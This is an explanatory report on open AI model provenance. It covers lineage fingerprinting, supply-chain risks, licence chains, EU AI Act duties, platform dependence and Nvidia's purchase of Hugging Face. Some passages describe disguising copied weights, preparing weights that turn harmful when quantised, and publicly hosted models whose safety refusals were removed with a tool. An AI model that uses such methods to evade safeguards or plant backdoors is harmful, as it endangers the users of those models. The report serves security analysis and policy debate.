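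The test measures how similar the two models are, unit by unit. It then shuffles one model's units and measures again, perhaps 99 times. If the models are unrelated, the original order is just one more random order, so it has a 1% chance of giving the highest of the 100 scores. This chance of getting a result at least this extreme is called the p-value. A faster version matches each unit to the most similar one in the other model and checks whether the matches are in the same positions. It can produce far smaller p-values.

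Small p-values are necessary when there are many possible parents. Comparing an unrelated model with 37 candidates at a 1% threshold would give a 31% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99³⁷), if the comparisons were independent.

Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. But someone who wants to hide a copy can fine-tune it and then reorder its hidden units. The reordering doesn't change the model's answers, but the basic test no longer works. *FNF* (2026) notes that rescaling weights can also disguise a copy. In some layers, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the result unchanged.

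A second test by Zhu and colleagues matches up the units before comparing them, so it still works if the units have been reordered. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. This test has no mathematically guaranteed error rate, although its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were close to what a true p-value would give.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, present a tool that makes such comparisons practical for ordinary users. It reads 100–300 megabytes from selected parts of a model's files instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. They tested it by comparing 15 models of documented origin with eight possible parents. Of the 120 pairs, 13 were true matches. The tool found all 13 and raised no false alarms on the other 107. With so few cases, the true error rates could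 still be almost 3% for false alarms and about 20% for misses, at the 95% confidence level.

The tool can also work out the recipe of a merged model, since merging adds up the parents' weights in fixed proportions. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. Fine-tuning after the merge makes this harder. The tool scores an exact merge close to 1 and a merge with later fine-tuning about 0.4, but a model that isn't a merge can reach 0.25. The tool therefore reports a merge only when the score is at least 0.30, and will miss some merges that have changed a lot since.

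A high similarity score is also hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied having derived its model from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days until someone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Compared with that range, 0.927 makes a common origin likely, but the group's analysis was taken offline, and no neutral party could repeat it during the dispute.

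### Testing lineage from the outputs

When the weights aren't available, a tester can compare the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that a derivative's answers resemble its parent's more than unrelated models' answers do. The test misses derivatives that have changed a lot, and gives false alarms when independent developers produce similar models. Using more prompts reduces the misses that are due to chance, and a stricter threshold reduces the false alarms, but neither helps much when the assumption is wrong.

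*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a set of a model's likely relatives rather than a yes-or-no answer. In an experiment with 50 candidates, two of which were true relatives, the set included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average, so it rarely included a wrong one.

Distillation, training a new model on another model's answers, is a problem for both approaches. The new model copies the other's behaviour but not its weights, so Zhu and colleagues' tests class the two as independent. Comparing answers may reveal the resemblance, but can't show whether the developer copied the weights or only the answers. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) presents another weight-based test and identifies merging, deliberate disguise and chance matches in large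 collections as problems that need more research.

### How flagged models spread

Lineage matters for safety because people keep building on models after a scanner has flagged them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, published in October 2026, followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's database had flagged by January. It found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in the code of 5,040 public GitHub projects. It also found 419 derivatives of 136 flagged models, and 43 of those derivatives were flagged too.

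"Vulnerable" is a broad label here, because Protect AI flags any ability to run code, and most models with that ability are probably harmless. The most referenced model, with 976 references in 350 projects, was one that Hugging Face uses for software tests. The count of 419 derivatives is probably too low, because the researchers relied on base-model labels.

The 43 flagged derivatives are weak evidence that models pass danger on to their derivatives. Hostile code in a pickle file is separate from the weights. It runs on the computer of anyone who opens the file to fine-tune the model, but it normally doesn't end up in the new file they save. A backdoor in the weights can pass to derivatives, but a scan for hostile code won't find it. Derivatives also often keep the risky pickle format. Of 24 models made from `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, a popular text classifier with a flagged pickle file,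 only four had switched to safetensors, and most of the 24 had not been scanned.

The researchers also analysed 1,156 Python files that refer to flagged models. None of the recurring code patterns they extracted included a hash or signature check before loading a model. They found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its reported weakness. This number is probably too high, because they counted a PyTorch call as unsafe if it left out `weights_only`, which has been on by default since version 2.6. The 48 calls that set `trust_remote_code=True` are clearer cases of unsafe loading.

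Tools such as `npm audit` warn developers of ordinary software when a package they use has a known flaw. But a warning about a model appears on that model's own page, so people who use a derivative of the model or a program that contains it may never see the warning.

### One model, three publishers

Imagine a company called Alder releases a language model and signs all its files. Birch, which makes software for hospitals, fine-tunes the model on medical letters and publishes the result. Casey, a volunteer, converts Birch's model to a 4-bit GGUF file, and a clinic downloads that file because it runs on an ordinary computer.

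| Publisher | What the clinic can check | Where the evidence breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Alder's signature on the base model | Nobody outside Alder can check what data it used |
| Birch | Birch's signature, if there is one, and the similarity to Alder's weights | Nothing shows what Birch's training added |
| Casey | Casey's signature, if there is one, and the similarity to Birch's weights | Nothing shows that the file is an exact conversion |

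Alder's signature stops being useful as soon as Birch changes the weights. Birch has to sign the new files itself, and can state which version of Alder's model it started from. Comparing the weights can confirm that statement, but not that Birch trained only on medical letters. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is still no efficient way to cryptographically link evidence about training data to the models derived from it.

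Casey's signature would identify Casey but wouldn't link the file to Birch's. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can validly sign an altered model. A similarity test isn't enough either. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model. But a backdoor that changes only a few weights would barely lower the score.

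The clinic, or someone it trusts, would have to repeat Casey's conversion and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai checked whether this was possible for 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data (a record of which weights matter most) were available. But none of the 198 recorded the full set-up of the conversion program, such as the processor type and compiler settings, and the GGUF format has no field for this. A third party therefore could not verify any of them from the recorded information.

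These details matter because computers round numbers in different ways. For example, 1.3 × 1.3 + 0.053 can give two different answers when rounded to two significant digits. A processor that rounds only at the end gets 1.743, which becomes 1.7. One that also rounds after the multiplication gets 1.7 + 0.053 = 1.753, which becomes 1.8. During quantisation, rounding differences like this can change the numbers in the final file, even when both conversions were done honestly.

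The zero is a result of poor records, though. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. They succeeded with only one using just the information in the model cards, but with seven on an ordinary PC processor when they added the exact number format of each block of weights and the right rounding setting. In their main comparison, one compiler setting made the results identical on both types of processor, with almost no effect on quality. The developers of conversion tools could remove much of the problem by making that setting the default.

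Casey would still have to publish the calibration file. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, it came out slightly different and changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

Even a perfect match would clear only Casey, not Birch. Birch could have prepared its weights to become harmful when quantised, as Egashira and colleagues did in their experiments, and an honest conversion would then reproduce the harmful model exactly.

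## Licences that are missing, wrong or in conflict

Tracing a model's ancestors also helps to show whether anyone may use it, because the terms on a base model or a training dataset can affect what people make from it. A licence is a rights holder's permission to use something, usually on conditions. On Hugging Face it normally appears as a label such as "apache-2.0", which the publisher chooses without any check by the hub. Three things can go wrong:

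- The publisher states no licence. Copyright law then reserves all rights to the owner, so silence is not permission. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, cite research in which 65.0% of models and 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence label.
- The publisher states a licence it had no right to grant. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, although the books' owners had agreed to nothing.
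- Nobody can meet all the terms at once. Suppose someone merges a model under the GPL, a software licence that forbids extra restrictions, with a model whose licence bans surveillance and requires every derivative to carry the ban. No licence for the merged model would satisfy both.

### Copyright and contract

A licence gets its legal force from other law, usually copyright or contract. Under copyright, someone who breaks a licence's conditions loses the permission it gave and becomes an infringer. A US appeals court applied this rule to open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). But the rule applies only if copyright protects the licensed material, and copyright may not protect model weights.

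Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright probably doesn't cover model weights. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the weights, and the US Copyright Office requires a human to have had creative control over a work. Copyright also excludes purely functional things such as procedures. Compiled software is also a file of unreadable numbers, and copyright protects it, but Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases* suggests that high-level control over training might be enough for authorship, but finds the objection about function harder to overcome. No court seems to have settled the matter.

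The EU also has a database right, which protects investment in assembling a collection and doesn't require an author. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights could qualify as such a collection, because people can retrieve the numbers one by one. This is doubtful, because a single weight means nothing without the others.

A developer can enforce a licence as a contract even without copyright, but only against people who agreed to the terms. The developer has a reasonable claim against a company that clicked to accept the licence, but a much weaker one against someone who downloaded a converted copy from a stranger and never saw the licence. US courts also disagree about whether a contract may forbid copying something that copyright does not protect.

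The owners of the training data may have a better claim on the weights than the developer does. Models sometimes memorise texts. If the weights count as a copy of a memorised book, every download makes another copy. In November 2025, a Munich court found that the model behind ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of Getty's pictures.

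Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work by asking how easily someone can extract it. With a short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B reproduces all or much of the first Harry Potter book, so they think a court would probably find a copy in it. Thousands of attempts produced no significant part of another novel, *Sandman Slim*, and they see no copy of that book. The answer could therefore differ for every book and every model, and fair use, a US defence, might excuse any copies. Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases, but this conclusion hardly favours them. It would expose publishers of open weights to more legal risk than closed developers, who don't distribute copies.

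### What the main kinds of licence allow

| Kind | Examples | Commercial use | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Yes | Keep the licence text and copyright notices |
| Copyleft | GPL | Yes | Publish derivatives under the same terms |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No | Credit the author |
| Use-restricted | OpenRAIL | Yes, except for banned uses | Pass the bans on to later users |
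| Company | Llama, Kimi K2.5 | Usually, with limits for large companies | Differ by company |

Permissive licences are the most common kind among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found them on 61.4% of the top 500, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. However, Longpre and colleagues found that, up to 2025, licences allowing any use were losing share of downloads to licences with acceptable-use policies, which list prohibited uses. For example, an OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to give medical advice.

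Meta's Llama licences are the best-known company licences. Anyone who passes on a Llama model has to include the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama", and the name of a derivative must begin with "Llama". Users also have to follow an acceptable-use policy. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse. (Voss, a blogger, writes that the licence lapses as soon as a company passes that number, but the text counts users only at the release date.)

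Other company licences resemble standard ones but add conditions. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a "modified MIT" licence that requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model prominently in commercial products, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in a reference database for licence scanners, classes the licence for the earlier Kimi K2 as permissive, but the count of the top 500 models excludes modified MIT licences from that category. A company that approves models by category could easily miss the credit requirement.

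Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that unfamiliar, restrictive and unclearly written licences add a legal risk that real open-source licences don't have. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence written for models. It grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law, so users don't need to settle which of these rights cover a model's weights.

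### The dispute over "open source"

Meta calls Llama open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, disagrees. That definition rules out licences that restrict what the software can be used for. The Initiative's separate definition for AI, from October 2024, requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must be free to use, study, change and share all of it for any purpose.

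A model can fail to qualify as open source because of its licence or because of what its developer withholds. Mistral Large 3 has an Apache 2.0 licence, but Mistral has not described its training data in enough detail for that. BLOOM, an older language model, came with its data and code, but its licence bans certain uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore treats openness as a spectrum and prefers the term "open-weight" for most models that people call open source.

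Some free-software advocates object that the AI definition lets developers keep the data itself secret, so nobody else can rebuild the model exactly or inspect everything it learned from. The Initiative replies that developers can't legally share some data, such as medical records. Meta also objects to the definition, saying that no single definition exists and that the older ones don't suit AI. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) objects even to the "open" in "open-weight", because outsiders can observe only what the finished model does.

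Meta calls its licence open source, although it restricts use by large companies. People who have used open-source software for years will reasonably assume that an open-source licence has no such restriction. Meta is right that weights differ from source code, but that is a poor reason to use the term.

### How often terms disappear

An early audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), had people trace the sources and licences of 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and their error rate for licences was above 50%.

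Laufer and colleagues compared licence labels in 320,065 pairs of a parent model and its derivative. The label changed in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000. Most changes went from company and use-restricted licences towards permissive and copyleft ones. Permissive licences generally let people publish derivatives on other terms, so a change isn't always a breach. But Google's licence for its Gemma models, which the researchers quote, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include Google's agreement, and labelling the derivative "Apache" doesn't meet that requirement by itself.

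Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licences of models with those of the software that uses them. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and used a method adapted from *PeaTMOSS* to find GitHub projects whose code loaded them. They then checked each pair of licences against a table of compatible licences. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) failed this check.

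This result depends heavily on the table. An EU table gave a failure rate of 3.2% at the same stage, and the one from *PeaTMOSS* gave 1.1%, mainly because older tables don't cover licences written for AI. In 109,214 of the failures, software under a permissive licence used a model under an AI-specific one. Many of these projects may be lawful. A program that downloads Llama when it starts contains no weights, so its author can publish the program's own code under the MIT licence without changing Llama's terms. Leaving out this type of failure reduces the rate to about 5%.

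The team's 2026 study traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no stated licence. When all three had a licence, permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time. Share-alike terms, which require derivatives to keep the same conditions, reached it in only 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%).

This contrast doesn't show that developers deliberately remove restrictions. About 91% of the software licences in the 2025 study's chains were permissive, so permissive terms would seem to be kept about 91% of the time even if programmers never looked at a model's licence. The chains also overlap heavily, because hundreds of models use the same few unlicensed datasets, such as the image collection ImageNet-1K.

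The popular text-search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, is labelled Apache 2.0. Its model card names 21 training datasets, of which nine state no licence and three have share-alike terms. Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering", on the assumption that a dataset's terms carry over to the model. They did not test that assumption, because they measured labels rather than legal obligations.

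A model with a correct licence label may still lack the documents that the licence requires. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* examined 4,077 models with permissive labels and found both the full licence text and a copyright notice in only 132 (3.2%). Users can't pass on a notice they never received, and the paper warns that reuse without it may fall outside the licence. But a publisher who chose the label would probably struggle to persuade a court that users had no permission.

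### A licence chain with four links

Suppose that Alder, the invented company from the previous section, licenses its model under an agreement that forbids using it for medical advice and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. Birch accepts these terms and fine-tunes the model on medical letters that a university shares under CC BY-NC 4.0. Casey quantises Birch's model and tags the file Apache 2.0. Dunlin, a software company, builds Casey's file into a paid program that summarises letters for clinics.

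| Step | Duties that survive | Where lawyers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Birch fine-tunes | Alder's two conditions, and the university's ban on commercial use of the letters | Whether the ban also covers a model trained on the letters |
| Casey quantises and adds the Apache tag | All the same duties, because a tag can't cancel them | Whether Alder's conditions bind Casey, who may never have agreed to them |
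| Dunlin sells the program | Whatever Alder and the university can enforce through copyright | Whether either of them has copyright in anything in the file |

The Apache tag is wrong whatever the courts decide about weights. Casey can't grant permission on behalf of Alder, and quantising is so mechanical that Casey probably has no rights in the result to license.

Alder's case against Dunlin depends on whether Alder holds copyright in the weights. If it does, Dunlin infringes by copying the file outside Alder's terms, even if Dunlin honestly believed the tag. If it doesn't, Alder has a contract with Birch, possibly one with Casey, and none with Dunlin. Alder could then sue Birch for failing to pass on the agreement but would find it hard to stop Dunlin, even if the program began recommending treatments.

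The university's terms certainly cover the letters. If Birch copied them for a commercial purpose, it needs a legal exception, such as fair use in the US. It is less clear whether the restriction also applies to the model. Jewitt and colleagues treat a non-commercial condition as "baked into the model itself", so Dunlin would have to find another model. By Lemley and Cooper's reasoning, the model contains copies of only those letters that someone can easily extract, and there may be none. The second view fits copyright law better, since a licence can restrict only what would otherwise need permission, but courts have not settled the question.

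Casey could correct the tag in a minute by replacing it with Alder's licence. The 2025 study estimated that choosing a different licence would also fix 86.4% of real failures between models and software. But changing the tag would not remove the university's claim, if it has one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies whatever the terms of a model's licence. It places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these are models that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and their providers have further duties.

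Under the EU AI Act, providers of open-source models don't have to supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, on request, to the authorities, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and it applies only if the provider makes no money from the model and publishes its weights, its architecture and information about its use.

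To qualify for the EU AI Act's open source exemptions, a model's licence must allow free access, use, modification and redistribution. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean* explains that a licence lacking any of these doesn't count as open source, although it can require attribution. This rules out non-commercial licences and, it appears, Llama's licence, which restricts use by large companies. The Act requires less information about training data than the Open Source Initiative does, so Mistral's Apache licence could qualify even though the model doesn't meet the Initiative's definition.

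People who modify a model usually take on none of these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Suppose Alder trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb, that took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Birch's fine-tuning on 50 million tokens would take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/100,000 of the threshold.

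If Alder's figure isn't available, Birch can use a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A modifier who exceeds the threshold normally has to document only the modification, unless the model has systemic risk.

Cursor may be over the threshold. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor executive, only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training would then have used three times as much computation as the original model, or nine times the threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a company can also become the provider without modifying a model, if it sells a product in the EU containing a model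 whose developer has clearly excluded that market.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

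The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm DLA Piper confirms that the Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The AI Act specifies what an open-source licence must allow, but the one-third threshold and the detailed reading of the licence conditions come from the Commission's guidelines. These aren't binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

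### Does anyone enforce the licences?

The record supports those who think the risk is mostly theoretical. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its terms of use, even though people were openly using image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney, not a developer, sued website owners over such images. Meta sent takedown notices for unofficial copies of the first Llama model but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

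The best-known dispute of 2026 ended without a lawsuit, and public embarrassment seems to have resolved it faster than a court would have. In March, a developer found an identifier for Kimi K2.5 in data from Cursor's Composer 2, whose interface didn't mention Kimi. Kimi's maker, Moonshot, first raised a possible breach of its licence, then confirmed that Cursor had an authorised commercial arrangement, as Tech Newsday reports.

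Courts enforce licences for ordinary software. In 2023, a court in Milan held that a company had infringed copyright by selling software without meeting the conditions of its permissive BSD licence. In 2024, a French appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for breaking the GPL. These cases apply most clearly to the Python code in a model's repository, which copyright protects whether or not it protects the weights.

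Claims over training data involve far more money. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The court had ruled that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. More than a hundred US lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending, but Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that disputes over training data generally involve developers, not the companies that deploy their models. Those companies still have less protection with an open model than with some hosted services, because these services promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, while the MIT and Apache licences disclaim liability.

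A student or hobbyist therefore has little reason to worry about a lawsuit. A company with a successful product has more reason to worry, because it can pay damages and would lose more if a court ordered it to destroy its copies of a model. Even before any lawsuit, a customer or an investor may ask the company for proof that it is allowed to use everything in the product. Dunlin may never hear from Alder or the university, but it can't honestly assure a hospital that it has all the permissions it needs.

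## Depending on one platform

Even if Dunlin had every permission it needed, it could still lose access to its model. A licence lets Dunlin use a copy of the file, but it doesn't oblige Casey to leave the file online or Hugging Face to keep serving it. If Dunlin's program downloads the model from the hub each time a clinic installs the program, Dunlin depends on both Casey and Hugging Face.

Dependence is the trouble that losing or replacing a supplier would cause, which is different from the supplier's popularity. The text-search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is one of the most downloaded on the hub, but it takes up less than 100 megabytes and many people have copies, so most of its users could replace a lost source within minutes. Casey's conversion of Birch's model may have only forty downloads, but if Casey deletes it and Dunlin has no copy, Dunlin has to get the model converted again, check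 that the new file summarises letters as well as the old one did, and explain the delay to its customers.

A hub can go down, or a file can disappear from it. A publisher or a government can cut a user off. The hub can change its rules about what it hosts, or a new owner can change how the whole service works. A copy on the user's own disk protects almost completely against an outage but helps very little with a change of owner.

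### What stops when the hub goes down

Hugging Face lists incidents on a public status page. Its *Degraded performance* (2026) records a minor one in Singapore, where some downloads slowed on the morning of 13 November, though error rates stayed low. The problem was in the delivery network, the servers that keep copies of files close to users. It affected only files that the network had not yet copied, such as those of obscure models, so people downloading well-known models may not have noticed it.

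A slow download can be as bad as a failed one. At one gigabyte per second, a new server fetches a 14-gigabyte model in 14 seconds. At 20 megabytes per second, the download takes nearly 12 minutes. Many companies use software that shuts down any server that isn't ready within a set time and starts another with an empty disk. If the limit were ten minutes, the software would keep replacing servers before any of them finished loading the model.

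The effect of a complete outage depends on what the user is doing at the time.

| Situation | One-hour outage | Permanent removal of the model |
|---|---|---|
| A server is already running the model | No effect, because the weights are in its memory | No effect until the user needs another copy |
| A service starts new machines with empty disks | The new machines can't load the model for an hour | They can't load it until somebody finds a copy and changes the address |
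| An automated build downloads the model for a test | The build fails, and works when somebody repeats it | Every build fails until somebody edits the code |

If the running server restarts during the outage, it will usually recover. Hugging Face's download library checks the hub for changes to the model, and if the hub doesn't respond, the library uses the copy in the local cache.

New machines have no cached copy of the model, so they can't load it while the hub is down. Suppose a service has ten machines that each answer 20 requests per second, and traffic rises from 200 to 300 requests per second during an hour-long outage. The service needs five more machines but can't start them, so about a third of the requests fail or wait. Companies that rent cheap machines which the cloud provider may take back at any time also can't replace the ones they lose during the outage. If each machine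 disappears about once a day, a group of ten loses an average of 0.4 machines per hour.

A build is the automatic process that turns source code into a finished program and tests it, often on a fresh machine. In an hour-long outage, a team that runs six builds an hour would have six failed builds and lose some time. Customers would probably not hear about it unless one of those builds contained an urgent security fix.

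### Models that disappear for good

In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted its repositories on Hugging Face, without explaining why publicly. One of them was `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`, an image generator whose address appeared in many tutorials, scripts and programs. Programs that loaded the model from that address suddenly broke unless they had a cached copy.

The licence allowed redistribution and many people had the files, so the weights were not at risk of being lost. Volunteers soon published them under a new account called stable-diffusion-v1-5, but somebody had to change the address in each affected program. The new account had no connection with Runway, so careful users also had to find an old hash and compare it with that of the new copy. A model with only a handful of users might not have had any volunteers to republish it. *PeaTMOSS* found that such disappearances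 are common.

Google closed a whole hub with much less trouble. In November 2023 it began redirecting TensorFlow Hub's addresses to Kaggle, and the old loading library kept working, so most users didn't have to do anything. But in March 2024 Google deleted a few models that nobody had moved to Kaggle. The move was smooth largely because Google owned both services and wanted users to switch to the new one. A hub that ran out of money might not be able to offer months of notice and working redirects.

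### Who can reach the hub

On Hugging Face, a publisher can "gate" a repository, requiring users to log in, accept conditions and share their contact details before they can download it. The publisher can approve requests automatically or one by one. The permission belongs to one account, and a program needs that account's access token to download the files. If the employee who accepted the conditions leaves and the company closes the account, servers started after that can't download the model, even though it is still on the hub.

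Governments can block a hub altogether. Semafor reported in October 2023 that people in China could no longer reach Hugging Face. Alibaba had launched its own hub, ModelScope, in November 2022, before the block, and losing the main foreign competitor must have helped it grow. Volunteers also set up mirrors, sites that serve copies of Hugging Face's repositories under the same names. A user in China only has to change the server address for the usual line of code to work again. But the user also has to trust whoever runs the mirror, since they could serve altered files.

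A block by the United States would work differently because Hugging Face is an American company, so the hub itself is subject to US law. In July, Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. Fortune (2026) links the fear of restrictions to Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose open models rival leading American ones on benchmarks at a much lower cost. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, and Nvidia's Huang signed a letter urging the government to support open models instead, along with more than twenty other companies. Hugging Face and Nvidia both stand to lose business from a ban, so they have a commercial reason to oppose one, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

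The effect of a ban would depend on its wording. A rule against using Chinese models in American companies would leave the files on Hugging Face, but a rule against hosting them could also remove them for a programmer in Brazil, who would then have to turn to ModelScope. Users have lost access through no fault of their own before. In 2019, GitHub restricted the accounts of people in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions.

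China has also proposed export controls. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a draft of 16 October would control the export of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Qwen models already on Hugging Face would presumably stay available. Future releases are less certain, because a new model isn't yet public and its developer might need a licence to publish it. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

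These rules matter even to people who don't use Chinese models directly, because either the Chinese or the American government could interrupt American developers' access to Chinese base models.

### How the hub decides what to host

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, examined how the company applies this policy to models whose safeguards have been removed so that they rarely refuse requests. In July, more than 6,500 models on the hub, or about one in 500, had labels indicating this. In early October, Hugging Face took down one whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Other models with similar descriptions stayed online, and the company did not respond when asked why it had removed only that one.

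The word "designed" makes the rule hard to apply. A model with its safeguards removed can help a thief or somebody testing their own company's defences, and a reviewer has little evidence of its purpose except the publisher's description. If Hugging Face judges by that description, a publisher can satisfy the rule by renaming the repository and leaving the weights unchanged.

Those who want more removals mostly argue that hosting these models puts them within reach of more people. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considers that different from offering the result to everybody. The underlying models are also becoming more useful to attackers. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which a recent open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In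 separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions.

The argument for hosting altered models begins with their many lawful uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says that it just turns a model into "an answering machine". The method and the original weights are public, so deleting the finished versions would stop only people who can't or won't run the tool. Security teams sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse, as Hugging Face's own team did in July. But an ordinary open-weight model was enough for that team, so the episode only partly supports hosting altered ones. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose 2024 paper laid the scientific basis for the method, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn.

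The case for removal looks strong for repositories whose owners advertise them for attacks. The policy already forbids them, and penetration testers, who are paid to break into clients' systems, would lose little without them. The case is much weaker for the other several thousand, because removing them would inconvenience lawful users and delay skilled criminals by only about an afternoon.

A user who builds on a model that is borderline under Hugging Face's policy has to plan for its removal. Hugging Face has treated similar models differently without giving a reason, so a security company can't tell from the policy whether the model it uses today will be on the hub next month.

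### What Nvidia is buying and what it has promised

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. EconoTimes reports that about $11.9 billion will go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay. Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 because it would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder and the founders wanted to stay independent (Forlini, 2026). Delangue explained the change of mind by saying "the planets aligned".

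The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). If all that revenue were profit and it never grew, Nvidia would need about 86 years to recover its money. Nvidia therefore expects either enormous growth or a benefit to its main business, selling the chips that run these models. Delangue plans for Hugging Face to reach 100 million users in the next few years.

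More people using open models means more demand for hardware, most of which Nvidia sells, so it gains from a hub that is large, free and trusted by everybody. It would also gain if the hub steered those people towards its chips over its competitors'. Stanciuc describes neutrality between chips and clouds as a big reason people use Hugging Face. That is plausible, though she gives no evidence of how many would leave without it. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all backed the company's last funding round, so part of Nvidia's payment will go to them.

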